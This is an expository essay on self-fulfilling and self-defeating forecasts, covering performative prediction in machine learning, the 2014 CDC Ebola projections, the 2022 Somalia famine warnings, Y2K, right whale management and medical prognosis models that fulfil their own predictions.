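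Sometimes the form of the forecast creates the jump. Before the 1948 US presidential election, forecasters were confident that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, but Truman won. Record and Pershing think the evidence suggests that this expectation changed how people voted, although they accept that polling errors are another possible explanation. If they are right, a forecast of a Truman victory might have elected Dewey. They ask whether anyone could have predicted the result correctly.

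A forecaster who only names a winner might be wrong whichever candidate they name. But suppose, using invented figures, that Dewey would get 49% of the vote after a forecast of 55% and 52% after a forecast of 45%, with his share changing steadily for forecasts in between. A forecast of about 50.4% would then come true. Simon had this kind of case in mind, and it answers the paradox in principle. Pollsters could not have found that forecast in 1948, because no poll could measure support, let alone voters' reaction to the forecast, to a fraction of a percentage point.

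### When several forecasts are correct

Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite difficulty, because more than one can be correct. Suppose a bank like Merton's has a 10% chance of failing when the published forecast is 30% or lower and a 90% chance when it is 70% or higher, and that the chance rises steadily in between. Forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% would then all be correct.

The forecast of 50% is correct but unstable. If an analyst publishes 51%, the actual chance becomes 52%. If the analyst then publishes 52%, the chance becomes 54%, and further updates raise it through 58%, 66% and 82% to 90%. Starting from 49%, the same procedure ends at 10%, so a difference of two percentage points in the first forecast determines whether the bank will probably survive.

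The analyst therefore chooses the outcome by choosing the forecast, perhaps without realising it. If an analyst publishes 90% for many such banks, about nine in ten will fail, and the forecasts will look perfectly calibrated. A colleague who publishes 10% for similar banks will have an equally good record, and most of those banks will still be open. Both analysts were right about the banks, so comparing their forecasts with the outcomes cannot favour one over the other.

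Palacio-Vera compares the two kinds of response in a model where each member of a large population chooses between two actions. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise expectations that turn out wrong.

If a substantial share of the population are hermits, the model settles into a stable equilibrium. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. This condition is less demanding than Grunberg and Modigliani's because people's own corrections do part of what the forecaster would otherwise have to do. If everyone is a tracker, the forecaster needs credibility rather than knowledge. When they all fully believe the forecast, they learn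 from it what to expect of each other, so a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't.

### Smith's "law of forecast feedback"

According to Record and Pershing, G. C. Smith's 1964 paper *The Law of Forecast Feedback* claims that reliable prediction is impossible in a system that responds to the prediction. This is false in general. The 50% forecast in the first warehouse example is a counterexample, and the 1954 argument shows that there is a correct forecast for every continuous response. The claim does hold for the manager who acts only above 50%.

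For Record and Pershing, the law is mainly about a conflict between accuracy and usefulness, and fixed points do not remove this conflict. In the first warehouse example, the correct forecast leaves a 50% chance of running out. A planner who published a forecast of 100% every week would be badly wrong but would reduce the chance to 20%, for as long as the manager kept believing the forecast.

They answer Smith that many forecasts of natural systems are repeated often, so forecasters can learn how people respond. They find the pessimism more understandable for single events, such as an election or a market collapse. In their simple ocean model, a forecaster who repeatedly uses the outcome as the next forecast reaches a value that they describe as both accurate and best at reducing the harm.

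The procedure converges only if the response is gentle enough, as in the warehouse. Even then, the accurate forecast may not do the most good, because exaggeration reduces the harm further if people are slow to notice it and stop listening. Record and Pershing expect most real cases to be more complicated than their example.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they trained models to make predictions about large numbers of people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), dates the field to *Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. One of its examples is a bank that trains a model on past borrowers to predict who will default. Applicants with a high predicted risk pay a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Others change their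 finances to lower their predicted risk. The bank's next set of data therefore differs from its training data, and if it trains a new model, people respond to that one too.

Researchers measure a model's errors with a loss, such as the squared error used in the Brier score. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from using the first one. Retraining on those data then leaves the model unchanged, so stability is a kind of fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces.

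Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that a model can be stable without being optimal, and vice versa. Stability is easier to check, because the bank only has to use the model, retrain it on the new data and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the bank would have to know how borrowers would respond to every other model.

Perdomo and colleagues gave a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. It involves three quantities:

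- ε is the most that the data can change for a given change in the model.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for a given change in the data.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly the data pin down the best model.

Retraining converges if εβ/γ is less than 1, and each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that ratio. When the model is a single published probability and the loss is squared error, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepness of the response. The condition is then that the steepness is less than 1, as in the warehouse example, where a slope of 0.6 led to convergence and a slope of 1.2 did not.

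Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears a poor prediction for an exam, gets discouraged and studies less. Suppose the chance of failing is 10% plus 0.8 times the predicted chance. The only stable prediction is then 50%. If a school starts by predicting 90% and keeps retraining, its prediction falls to 82%, then 76%, and gradually approaches 50%. As it does, the expected squared error rises from 0.154 to 0.25, the highest possible in this example. The paper proves that methods for finding stable models can converge on the model with the greatest loss.

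This is because squared error rewards predictability as well as correctness. A prediction of 50% is exactly right, but the result is then as uncertain as a coin toss. Predicting certain failure makes failure 90% likely, so the expected error is only 0.1. Predicting certain success gives the same error and makes passing 90% likely, so a model with the lowest possible expected error may still be one that leaves the student with a 10% chance of passing.

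Stable models are close to optimal when people respond only weakly. For stronger responses, *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives conditions under which the performative loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a forecaster can search directly for its lowest point. With a straight-line response and squared error, the loss has this shape whenever the slope is below 0.5. This includes every self-defeating response, however steep, but not the student's response, which has a slope of 0.8.

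Other researchers made stability easier to reach. The original condition requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss is not. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the stability results to neural networks by assuming that the data respond to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This assumption is also more realistic, since a borrower sees the interest rate and not the network's parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds, in theory and in experiments, that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest improves convergence. The planner's halfway correction works on a similar principle.

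The 2020 framework also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had seen. Later "stateful" versions drop this assumption, which would not hold for a manager who remembers last month's false alarms. Finding the optimal model remains much harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that it generally requires exploring the whole range of possible responses, although someone who understood the responses well enough to simulate them could do this without testing each model on real people.

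### Forecasting each action separately

The planner can publish a forecast for each action the manager might take, without having to work out which one the manager will choose. Suppose the chance of running out is 80% without a rush order and 5% with one. If the planner publishes both figures and the manager places the order, the 5% is correct, and the 80% is still the correct chance of running out had the manager not ordered. This is called a conditional forecast, and it works even for the manager who orders only when the forecast chance is above 50%, for whom no single number was correct.

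Record and Pershing note that researchers have often treated problems of this kind as scenario projections. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the forecast can affect the outcome only by changing the named action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The chance of the event given each action is then the same whatever the forecaster publishes, so those chances are the correct conditional forecast.

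The same paper also shows that, with enough data and a suitable model, a single round of retraining then gives a correct, stable and optimal forecast, provided that each action always has some chance of being taken. "Optimal" here refers only to the gap between the forecast and the true chance, not to the unpredictability that made the student's 50% look so bad.

The proviso about actions matters because nobody learns whether the 80% was right if the manager always orders when the forecast recommends it. The record would look the same if the planner had published 60% or 95%. Ordinary scoring rules can even reward a forecaster for misreporting the chance of an outcome under an action that nobody then takes.

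The guarantee fails when the forecast also affects the outcome in ways other than through the named action. Suppose a competitor reads the planner's figures too, and sends its own stock to the area if either figure is above 50%. Customers then buy from the competitor, and the warehouse doesn't run out whatever the manager does. If the competitor stays away, the chance of running out is 80% without a rush order and 60% with one. Publishing 80% and 60% brings in the competitor, which makes both figures wrong. If both published figures are 50% or below, the competitor stays away and both are too low. No pair of figures is correct as long as the manager might take either action.

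Boeken and colleagues prove, with a more abstract example of this sort, that the guarantee fails whenever such a second route exists. Some conditional forecasts will still be correct, but knowing which routes exist is no longer enough to be sure that a given one is. The planner can restore the guarantee by adding the competitor's decision to the conditions and publishing four figures instead of two. Ten such yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 figures.

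The bank faces both situations. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that it could account for the effect of interest rates by predicting each applicant's risk of default at each rate. But applicants could still rearrange their finances to get a better prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, describes similar behaviour in a hospital, where patients who know that high-risk cases get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms.

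A conditional forecast can also fail because of what the manager knows. Suppose the supplier's drivers strike in 10% of weeks, and the manager sometimes hears of a strike before the planner does. After a rush order, the chance of running out is 40% in a strike week and 2% in any other. If the planner's figures are alarming enough that the manager orders every week, stock runs out after about 6% of orders. If they are reassuring enough that the manager orders only on hearing of a strike, stock runs out after 40% of orders. The correct figure for "if the manager orders" again depends on what the planner publishes, even though the forecast affects only the order. To fix this, the planner would have to add the strike to the conditions, which is possible only if the manager mentions it. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that the chances don't depend on the forecast may be hard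 to justify in practice.

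## Self-defeating forecasts: prevented events and lost credibility

Suppose the planner forecasts a 70% chance of running out, the manager places the rush order and the shelves stay full. The company's records would then show a warning, a supplier's bill and ordinary sales figures for the week. They would show the same if the planner had misread the data and the warehouse had never been at risk, so someone checking the forecast a year later could easily confuse a prevented shortage with a false alarm.

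Public warnings cause the same confusion on a much larger scale. People spent large sums after an Ebola estimate in 2014, a famine projection in 2022 and years of warnings about the Y2K computer bug, and the worst did not happen. In each case, some credited the response, while others could point to a faulty prediction, a danger that was already receding or good luck.

### The CDC's Ebola estimate

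The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its best-known Ebola estimate on 26 September 2014, six months after the first reports of the West African epidemic. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model that moved people day by day from susceptible to incubating, infectious and recovered. The number of people each patient infected depended on whether the patient was in a treatment unit, in simpler isolation at home or in the community, or at home without effective isolation.

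Using reports up to late August, the model projected about 8,000 reported cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the end of September and 550,000 by 20 January 2015. The team estimated that official counts included only two in five cases, which would put the true total by that January date at about 1.4 million.

The jump from 8,000 to 550,000 comes from repeated doubling. Combined cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, they would double 5.6 times in the 112 days from the end of September to 20 January, rising from 8,000 to about 390,000. The model's figure was higher because cases in Liberia were doubling faster and made up a growing share of the total. With a doubling time of 30 days, the total would reach only about 106,000, so even a modest slowdown would make the model's January figure far too high.

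The estimate applied only "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". Meltzer and colleagues noted that governments had recently promised more help, and wrote that the higher figures would become very unlikely as that help arrived. They also modelled a response in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, and found that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. Each 30-day delay in starting the response would roughly triple daily cases at the peak.

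The 550,000 figure was therefore a scenario projection, but many people treated it as a forecast. Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* reported that the CDC had "predicted" up to 1.4 million infections. Martin Meltzer, who led the modelling, also called the projections "forecasts" when he told the magazine that they assumed nothing would change.

A great deal did change. The United States sent about 3,000 military personnel to West Africa, and by March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion in aid. The final count for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone was 28,610 cases and 11,308 deaths (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017, *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*). The case total was only about 5% of the projected 550,000, even though it covered an extra country and many more months.

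On 4 November 2014, *Models overestimate Ebola cases* (Butler, 2014), a news story in *Nature*, reported that new cases in Liberia seemed to be levelling off and that this raised questions about how useful models were in an outbreak. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), published in January with new and much lower estimates, attributed the falling numbers in Liberia and Guinea largely to more hospital care, community care centres, home isolation and safe burials.

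The dates don't fit that explanation perfectly if the published estimate is supposed to have set off the response. In Liberia's Lofa County, weekly cases fell from 153 in mid-August to four at the end of October, according to CIDRAP's *Studies firm up recent Ebola declines in parts of Liberia*. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, by Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, covers the county that contains the capital, Monrovia, and had about half of Liberia's cases. The number of bodies collected there after suspected Ebola deaths peaked in the week of 15 September. Since people die of Ebola a week or more after catching it, infections there had probably peaked by early September, before the estimate came out.

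Officials saw modelling results before the public did, and some aid was already on its way. But much of the most visible American help arrived too late to explain the fall in cases. Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients* reports that all but one of the 11 centres built by the US military in Liberia opened after 22 December.

Liberians had also reacted to the epidemic itself. Nyenswah and colleagues describe community leaders who traced contacts, insisted on safe burials and quarantined households. They usually acted after a neighbour had fallen ill, so they did not need the CDC's forecast to prompt them. The researchers thought these efforts might have contributed substantially to the decline, along with treatment and public education, but could not say how much each had done.

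There is also good evidence of model error. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies and found that 18 of 22 models that assumed no further response had forecast too many cases. A response would also make such forecasts too high, so data from individual districts are stronger evidence. Chowell and colleagues found that district cases mostly grew more slowly than exponentially from the first few rounds of infection. This happened even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale control effort. Ebola spreads mainly through close contact, so a patient's family may all be infected or isolated before the virus reaches many strangers. The slower growth was not visible in national totals, and district data became public only in November 2014.

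*Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* notes that the vast majority of people were still susceptible, so the epidemic did not end for lack of people to infect either. The paper also cites an earlier analysis of Monrovia's county that projected 170,000 cases at worst and 40,000 at best, with the lower figure assuming a much greater effort to control the disease. The county had reported only about 3,000 by early November. Even allowing for many unreported cases, 40,000 looks too high, and omitting the response can't explain the error because that figure already assumed one.

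The response probably made more difference in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic peaked later, in November. In *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone*, Kucharski, Camacho and colleagues fitted a model to each district's cases and then ran it again without the extra treatment beds. They estimated that the beds had prevented 56,600 cases by early February 2015, with a range of 48,300 to 84,500, and that opening them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. The estimate of 56,600 assumes that 60% of cases were recorded. It falls to 29,200 if 40% were recorded and rises to 148,000 if 80% were.

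In the version without beds, Kucharski and colleagues still let transmission fall for other reasons, such as changes in behaviour. If they had kept transmission at its early level, their estimate of cases prevented would have been enormous. They thought constant transmission was unrealistic because people had changed their behaviour in earlier Ebola outbreaks without outside help.

The CDC's later account, *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues), cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. The response in the two countries therefore probably prevented tens of thousands of cases, which is a great achievement but far short of half a million. Most of the gap between the forecast and the final count probably came from assuming that exponential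 growth would continue.

### The famine projected in Somalia

Somalia's worst drought in 40 years began in 2021. GPPi's *IAHE* (2025), an evaluation of the humanitarian response, notes that famine had been declared there twice in three decades. Experts decide whether to call a crisis a famine using the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a hunger scale whose fifth and worst phase is Famine. An area normally qualifies when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

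On 5 September 2022 the experts projected Famine between October and December in two districts of southern Somalia, Baidoa and Burhakaba, and among displaced people in Baidoa town. The projection applied "in the absence of significant humanitarian assistance" reaching those most in need (ReliefWeb, 2022). An outside panel, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2022), reviewed the analysis, and its report included a minority report.

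The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service, worded the condition in two ways. Its press release (FEWS NET, 2022) described a hypothetical case in which no food aid would be delivered in November and December. Its *Somalia Food Security Alert* (2022) said that available information pointed to minimal aid in those months because money was short. This wording is close to an ordinary forecast, because it describes what the forecasters then had reason to expect. Donors were among the readers, and they could change the assumption by funding aid.

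Many did. Arab News' *Aid staves off Somalia famine, for now* reports that new money brought the American contribution for the year to $1.3 billion. Samantha Power, head of the US Agency for International Development, said the committee's warnings served "not as a stamp of inevitability, but as an alarm bell". The UN sought $2.27 billion for its Somalia plan in 2022 but was still more than $1 billion short in mid-December, according to Global Issues' *Somalia* (2022).

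In December the IPC announced that hunger and malnutrition had not reached famine levels. UN News' *Somalia* reported that the UN's humanitarian office attributed this to local communities and relief teams. But The Irish Times' *Somalia in crisis but not yet at famine levels* (2022) gives the IPC's estimate that 214,000 people were in the worst category of hunger, and quotes its finding of "excess cumulative deaths". Famine is a threshold for a whole area, so thousands can starve in a place that never crosses it. A yes-or-no score for the September projection would record only that there was no famine.

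The IPC then projected Famine for April to June 2023, partly because it expected aid to fall. That famine did not occur either. In March, FEWS NET's *Somalia expected to avert Famine, but the risk of Famine remains credible* (2023) attributed the better outlook to aid that had reached millions of people and to rains at the end of 2022 that had been heavier than in the previous two seasons.

The main rival explanation is the rain, which came in the same months as the aid. The September projection may also have somewhat underestimated how well families would cope, or the situation may have been so borderline that a small improvement in either food or rain was enough to prevent famine. The case for prevention is still stronger than in Liberia, because the projection identified a food shortage, the food arrived, and food affects starvation directly. It is still uncertain how much of the money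 came because of the warning, since donors had been giving to Somalia for decades and could see the drought for themselves.

### The year 2000 problem

Many computer programs written in the twentieth century stored years as two digits to save space. After 1999, such a program might treat "00" as 1900. A bank's software could then calculate interest over minus 99 years, and a hospital's could miscalculate every patient's age. Engineers warned that unrepaired systems would fail, and the boldest predictions included power cuts, empty shops and grounded aircraft.

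Governments and companies spent several years finding and correcting the faults. Common estimates put the worldwide cost between $300 billion and $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and no country's power grid or banking system collapsed. Some systems did fail. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

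Critics, including the economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea had started Y2K repairs late and spent far less on them than the United States or Britain, yet also had few serious failures. Many small businesses and schools in the richer countries had done little and were fine too. The critics argued that if repairs had prevented a disaster, those that did little should have suffered one.

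The Ebola and Somalia cases lack a comparison like this one, which is strong evidence against the most extreme predictions but weaker evidence that the repairs were useless. Many countries that spent less also relied less on computers. Those that started late could install corrected versions of foreign software and learn from others which equipment needed no attention, so some of the money spent in America also protected Italy. A small shop could wait for its till to fail and then fix it, but a bank that discovered thousands of faults on the same morning would have had much more trouble.

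There was also more direct evidence than anyone could have for an epidemic, because engineers could set a copy of a system to 1 January 2000 and see what happened. If a payroll program failed this test, they knew what the repair had prevented. The tests could not show what would have happened if many organisations had failed at once, as the most frightening predictions assumed. The faults were real and many needed fixing before the deadline, but the comparisons suggest that a cheaper programme, which fixed essential systems first and others only when they broke, would have worked nearly as well.

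### How a successful warning loses its audience

The next warning after a prevented disaster has to reach people who remember that nothing happened. Record and Pershing built a simple mathematical model of this for forecasts that come out repeatedly. In each period there is some level of harm, such as deaths in an endangered species. It depends on the previous level and on chance, and people reduce it when they respond to a forecast:

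harm = harm expected without a response + chance − response × trust

The response grows with the forecast, up to a limit. Trust is a number between zero and one that depends on how accurate the last forecast turned out to be:

trust = e^(−k × |forecast − outcome| / outcome)

Trust is 1 for a perfect forecast and close to 0 for a very inaccurate one. The constant *k* sets how harshly people judge errors.

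In a simplified version with invented figures, the warehouse would leave 100 customer orders unfilled each week if the manager did nothing. When the manager fully trusts the planner, the manager prevents 0.6 unfilled orders for each one forecast. The planner always publishes 100, the number expected if the manager does not respond, and the manager judges errors harshly, with *k* equal to 3.

In the first week the manager trusts the planner, and only 40 orders go unfilled. The forecast of 100 now looks far too high, so trust falls to about 1%. In the second week the manager does almost nothing, and 99 orders go unfilled. The planner now looks accurate, so trust returns to 98%, and in the third week only 41 orders go unfilled. The swings continue indefinitely, and the manager listens to the planner only after a bad week.

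With a more forgiving manager (*k* = 1), the swings shrink, going from 40 to 87, 49, 79 and 54 and eventually settling at about 65. Trust settles at 58%, so the manager continues to partly believe a forecast that is always too high. When Record and Pershing instead let people average a forecaster's accuracy over several periods, the forecasts were reliable for a while, with occasional lapses.

The model was not fitted to any real audience. People in it look only at the gap between forecast and outcome, and never consider whether their own response caused it. In reality, a manager who ordered extra stock knows why the shelves are full, but the company's finance director, who sees only the bill, may not. Loss of trust is therefore more likely among people far from the response, such as taxpayers in a donor country who have heard warnings of two famines in Somalia that never came. Trust also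 recovers too easily in the model, where a single disaster restores it almost completely.

### Good news about right whales

A reassuring forecast can also defeat itself, by persuading people to stop doing what made the outlook good. Record and Pershing think this may have happened with the North Atlantic right whale. For roughly the first decade of the 2000s, US managers set the official yearly allowance for deaths from human causes at zero. The population grew until 2010. Managers then raised the allowance, and soon afterwards there was a rise in deaths caused by people, mostly through ship strikes and fishing gear.

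Record and Pershing compared 25 years of allowances with the deaths that people caused. The correlation was strongest between each allowance and the deaths four years later. They also ran a Granger test and found that past allowances helped to predict deaths beyond what past deaths alone could predict (p < 0.05).

This evidence is suggestive but weak. A Granger test cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely changes first, and Record and Pershing themselves cite work on its flaws. The data are twenty-five yearly figures for one species, with essentially one rise and one fall. Picking the best of several possible delays also makes a strong correlation more likely to arise by chance.

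Record (2021), in *The Intertwined Futures of Whales and Humans*, explains that ocean warming in the same years shifted currents and reduced the supply of the tiny crustaceans that the whales eat. The whales searched for food over a wider area, including places outside the protected zones, where more of them died. This would have happened whatever the managers had calculated.

Fewer than 400 whales were left by 2021, but the allowance itself can't have permitted many deaths, because even after the increase it was less than one whale a year. If the forecast mattered, it was probably because people relaxed their efforts to protect whales more generally, as Record suggests. Evidence of that would have to come from fishing rules, ship speeds or conservation spending, none of which the correlation includes.

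Whatever caused the whales' decline, the mechanism is plausible and awkward for managers. They want people to respond to bad news and would prefer them not to respond to good news, but it is hard to achieve both by publishing a single number.

### Accuracy against influence

Record and Pershing describe a conflict between two goals in forecasting: the accuracy directive, which is to minimize the total relative error of the forecasts, and the influence directive, which is to minimize the total harm. A planner whose pay depends on accuracy may publish different numbers from one who wants full shelves.

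Accurate forecasts preserve the manager's trust, which affects how many orders go unfilled in later weeks. With a fully trusting manager, the correct forecast in the last example is 62.5 unfilled orders, because the manager's response then reduces 100 to 62.5. A planner who publishes that number every week is always right and keeps the manager's full trust. In the first week, publishing 100 works much better, leaving only 40 orders unfilled. Over time, though, publishing 100 averages about 70 unfilled orders a week across the harsh manager's swings and settles at 65 with the more forgiving manager, so publishing 62.5 leaves fewer orders unfilled in both cases. If the manager is more forgiving still, with *k* equal to 0.5, publishing 100 gives the better result, with about 58 unfilled orders.

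Whether exaggeration works therefore depends on how long the audience takes to notice. Someone who issues a forecast every week has more reason to be honest. Exaggeration is most likely to work in a single emergency, when the forecaster may never need to persuade the same people again.

The Ebola estimate is the obvious example to use in defence of a frightening forecast. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". Meltzer told Scientific American that policymakers needed to know that millions of people could be infected. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, describes the model as key to making the American and global response faster and larger. Even Chowell and colleagues, who criticise the assumption of exponential growth, think the dire estimates were probably the catalyst for a strong international response. If tens of thousands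 of people avoided Ebola partly because a spreadsheet model alarmed officials who could act, that benefit seems to far outweigh a few embarrassing headlines.

There is no evidence that the CDC inflated its figures on purpose, and it stated its conditions openly, but it chose to emphasize a distant and dramatic date. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and the estimate for 20 January ran almost five months beyond the data. Even an honest headline figure can mislead when the caution about it is left to the list of limitations.

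Alarm can send money to the wrong place, but the argument for exaggeration assumes that more alarm leads to more of the right action. Deploying the US military cost $360 million, not including the cost of building and running the treatment centres, which received 28 patients. That money could have paid for other health care in some of the world's poorest countries. A forecaster who exaggerates one danger diverts resources from people facing other dangers, usually without knowing who those people are.

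Exaggeration also takes a decision away from the people responsible for it. Suppose the planner believes the chance of running out is 20% but reports 70% because shortages are unpleasant. The manager may know that a rush order this week would delay medicine for another warehouse, and might reasonably have decided against it if the planner had reported 20%.

Once people suspect forecasters of exaggerating, they discount honest forecasts too. If aid agencies usually double their estimates of the risk, donors will learn to halve every figure. When an agency accurately reports a 60% chance of famine, donors will assume the chance is 30%, and the agency can convey the real risk only by exaggerating too.

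The best reason for an early alarm is that waiting may do far more harm than acting unnecessarily. This can justify acting on a low probability, and the forecaster can say so without changing the probability. In the earlier flood example, it was worth paying households whenever the chance of a flood was above 25%. An official can say "the chance is 30%, and that is high enough to act", and people will still believe the official after the seven times in ten that no flood comes. Exaggeration is easiest to defend when the decision-maker is plainly ignoring a grave danger and there is no time to argue, but forecasters are likely to think they are in that position more often than they are.

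### Who gets credit when nothing happens

The manager who acts on a forecast has a similar problem to the planner who issues it. Suppose a rush order costs $2,000, a shortage costs $10,000, and the order reduces the chance of a shortage from 70% to 10%. The order reduces the average loss from shortages by $6,000, three times its cost, so it is clearly right. But nine times out of ten, the week's accounts will show a $2,000 expense and no shortage. The manager is responsible for that expense, and nobody can show that a shortage would have happened without the order.

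In a warehouse this should correct itself. A manager who never orders will run out in about seven such weeks out of ten, and the owners will soon notice. With rare disasters, people may not notice for decades. If the chance of a flood is 3% a year, a manager who stays in the job for five years has an 86% chance of never seeing one. A manager who cancels the flood defences will probably look thrifty and leave a successor to deal with the damage.

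Waiting until the danger is visible is also safer for a manager's reputation. When the shelves are half empty, everyone can see why the order was necessary, and a manager who restocks at the last minute may get more praise than one who prevented the shortage at a lower cost. Early action looks worst when it turns out to be more than enough. WGBH's *What should Liberia do with its empty Ebola treatment units* (2015) reports that some of the American-built units never saw a patient. Tolbert Nyenswah, who led Liberia's response, defended them by saying that Liberia had asked for them when construction began. That is the right standard for the decision to start building, but it does not cover the decision to continue after cases had fallen.

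The same lack of evidence can also benefit people who did nothing useful. Any agency can claim that its work prevented a disaster, and the agency that issued the warning often helped to lead the response. In Liberia and Somalia, the organisations that credited the response with the better outcome had taken part in it. They may well have been right, but they would have had reason to say the same if the danger had passed by itself. Funders who believe every such claim reward false alarms, but rejecting them all teaches managers to wait for the disaster. Funders therefore need the methods for telling a prevented disaster from a mistaken forecast, covered in a later section, as much as the people who score the forecasts do.

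## Self-fulfilling forecasts in medicine and business

A self-fulfilling forecast can look excellent after doing harm, whereas a forecast that prompts people to prevent an event can look wrong even if it did a lot of good. Suppose the warehouse planner expects a new kettle to sell only 20 units in its first month. The manager orders 20, and they all sell. The forecast was exactly right, but sales would also have stopped at 20 if 200 customers had wanted the kettle.

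The manager's order made the forecast come true by limiting how many kettles customers could buy. A decision can also make a forecast come true by withdrawing help from someone expected to do badly, or by turning the forecast into a target. The usual accuracy figures can look good in all these situations, so a manager needs other evidence to detect harm.

### Prognosis and the withdrawal of life support

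Doctors treating a patient in a coma may have to decide whether to continue life support. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, the philosopher Mayli M. describes an imaginary patient, Chris, whose brain tests predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a prolonged disorder of consciousness such as a vegetative state. The doctors withdraw life support because of this prognosis, and Chris dies. The prediction comes true whether or not Chris would have recovered with more treatment.

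Suppose a test gives 100 patients a poor prognosis, but ten of them would recover if kept on life support. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, they all die and the test seems to have been right every time. A much worse test, wrong about 30 of the 100, would have the same perfect record. Doctors normally judge a test by comparing its results with what later happens to the patients, but here that comparison can't show which test is better.

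Mayli M. calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway but now happens because of the prediction. With the better test, ten of the predictions are transformative and 90 are operative. Only the ten transformative predictions prevent a recovery, but Mayli M. argues that the other 90 matter too. Nobody can tell which deaths belong to which group, so doctors can't find their mistakes and improve the test.

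This argument is about an invented patient and doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Mayli M. also writes that self-fulfilling predictions "are always true", which holds only if doctors act on every poor prognosis. If they withdraw life support from 80 of the 100 patients and two of the other 20 recover, the test's errors become visible, but the test still appears to be right 98% of the time when the true figure is 90%. The 20 patients may also be unusual. For example, their families may have insisted on continuing treatment because the patients were young.

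### A harmful model that ranks patients well

Most medical decisions are less final than withdrawing life support, and some patients do well without treatment. A model's record then contains errors, so people can measure whether its predictive performance improves or worsens after doctors start to use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that performance can improve because the model is harming patients.

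Their main example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

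Suppose, using invented figures, that the hospital sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the first group would still have survived, but only 20 of the second. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. If the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80.

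To check the model, the hospital measures its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is the average of two shares. Here these are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths among patients with fast-growing ones:

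before: ½ × 60/100 + ½ × 60/100 = 0.60

after: ½ × 60/80 + ½ × 80/120 ≈ 0.71

The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 because 20 people died who would otherwise have survived, and the model had already ranked them as likely to die. A manager who sees the increase might wrongly conclude that the model works even better in practice than in testing.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because it concerns the ranking and not the stated probability. They prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never does harm and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook. This is true however well or badly the model performed on past patients. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment worked about equally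 well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, partly to spare people with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. If one group of patients has always had worse care, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold a treatment that would have worked.

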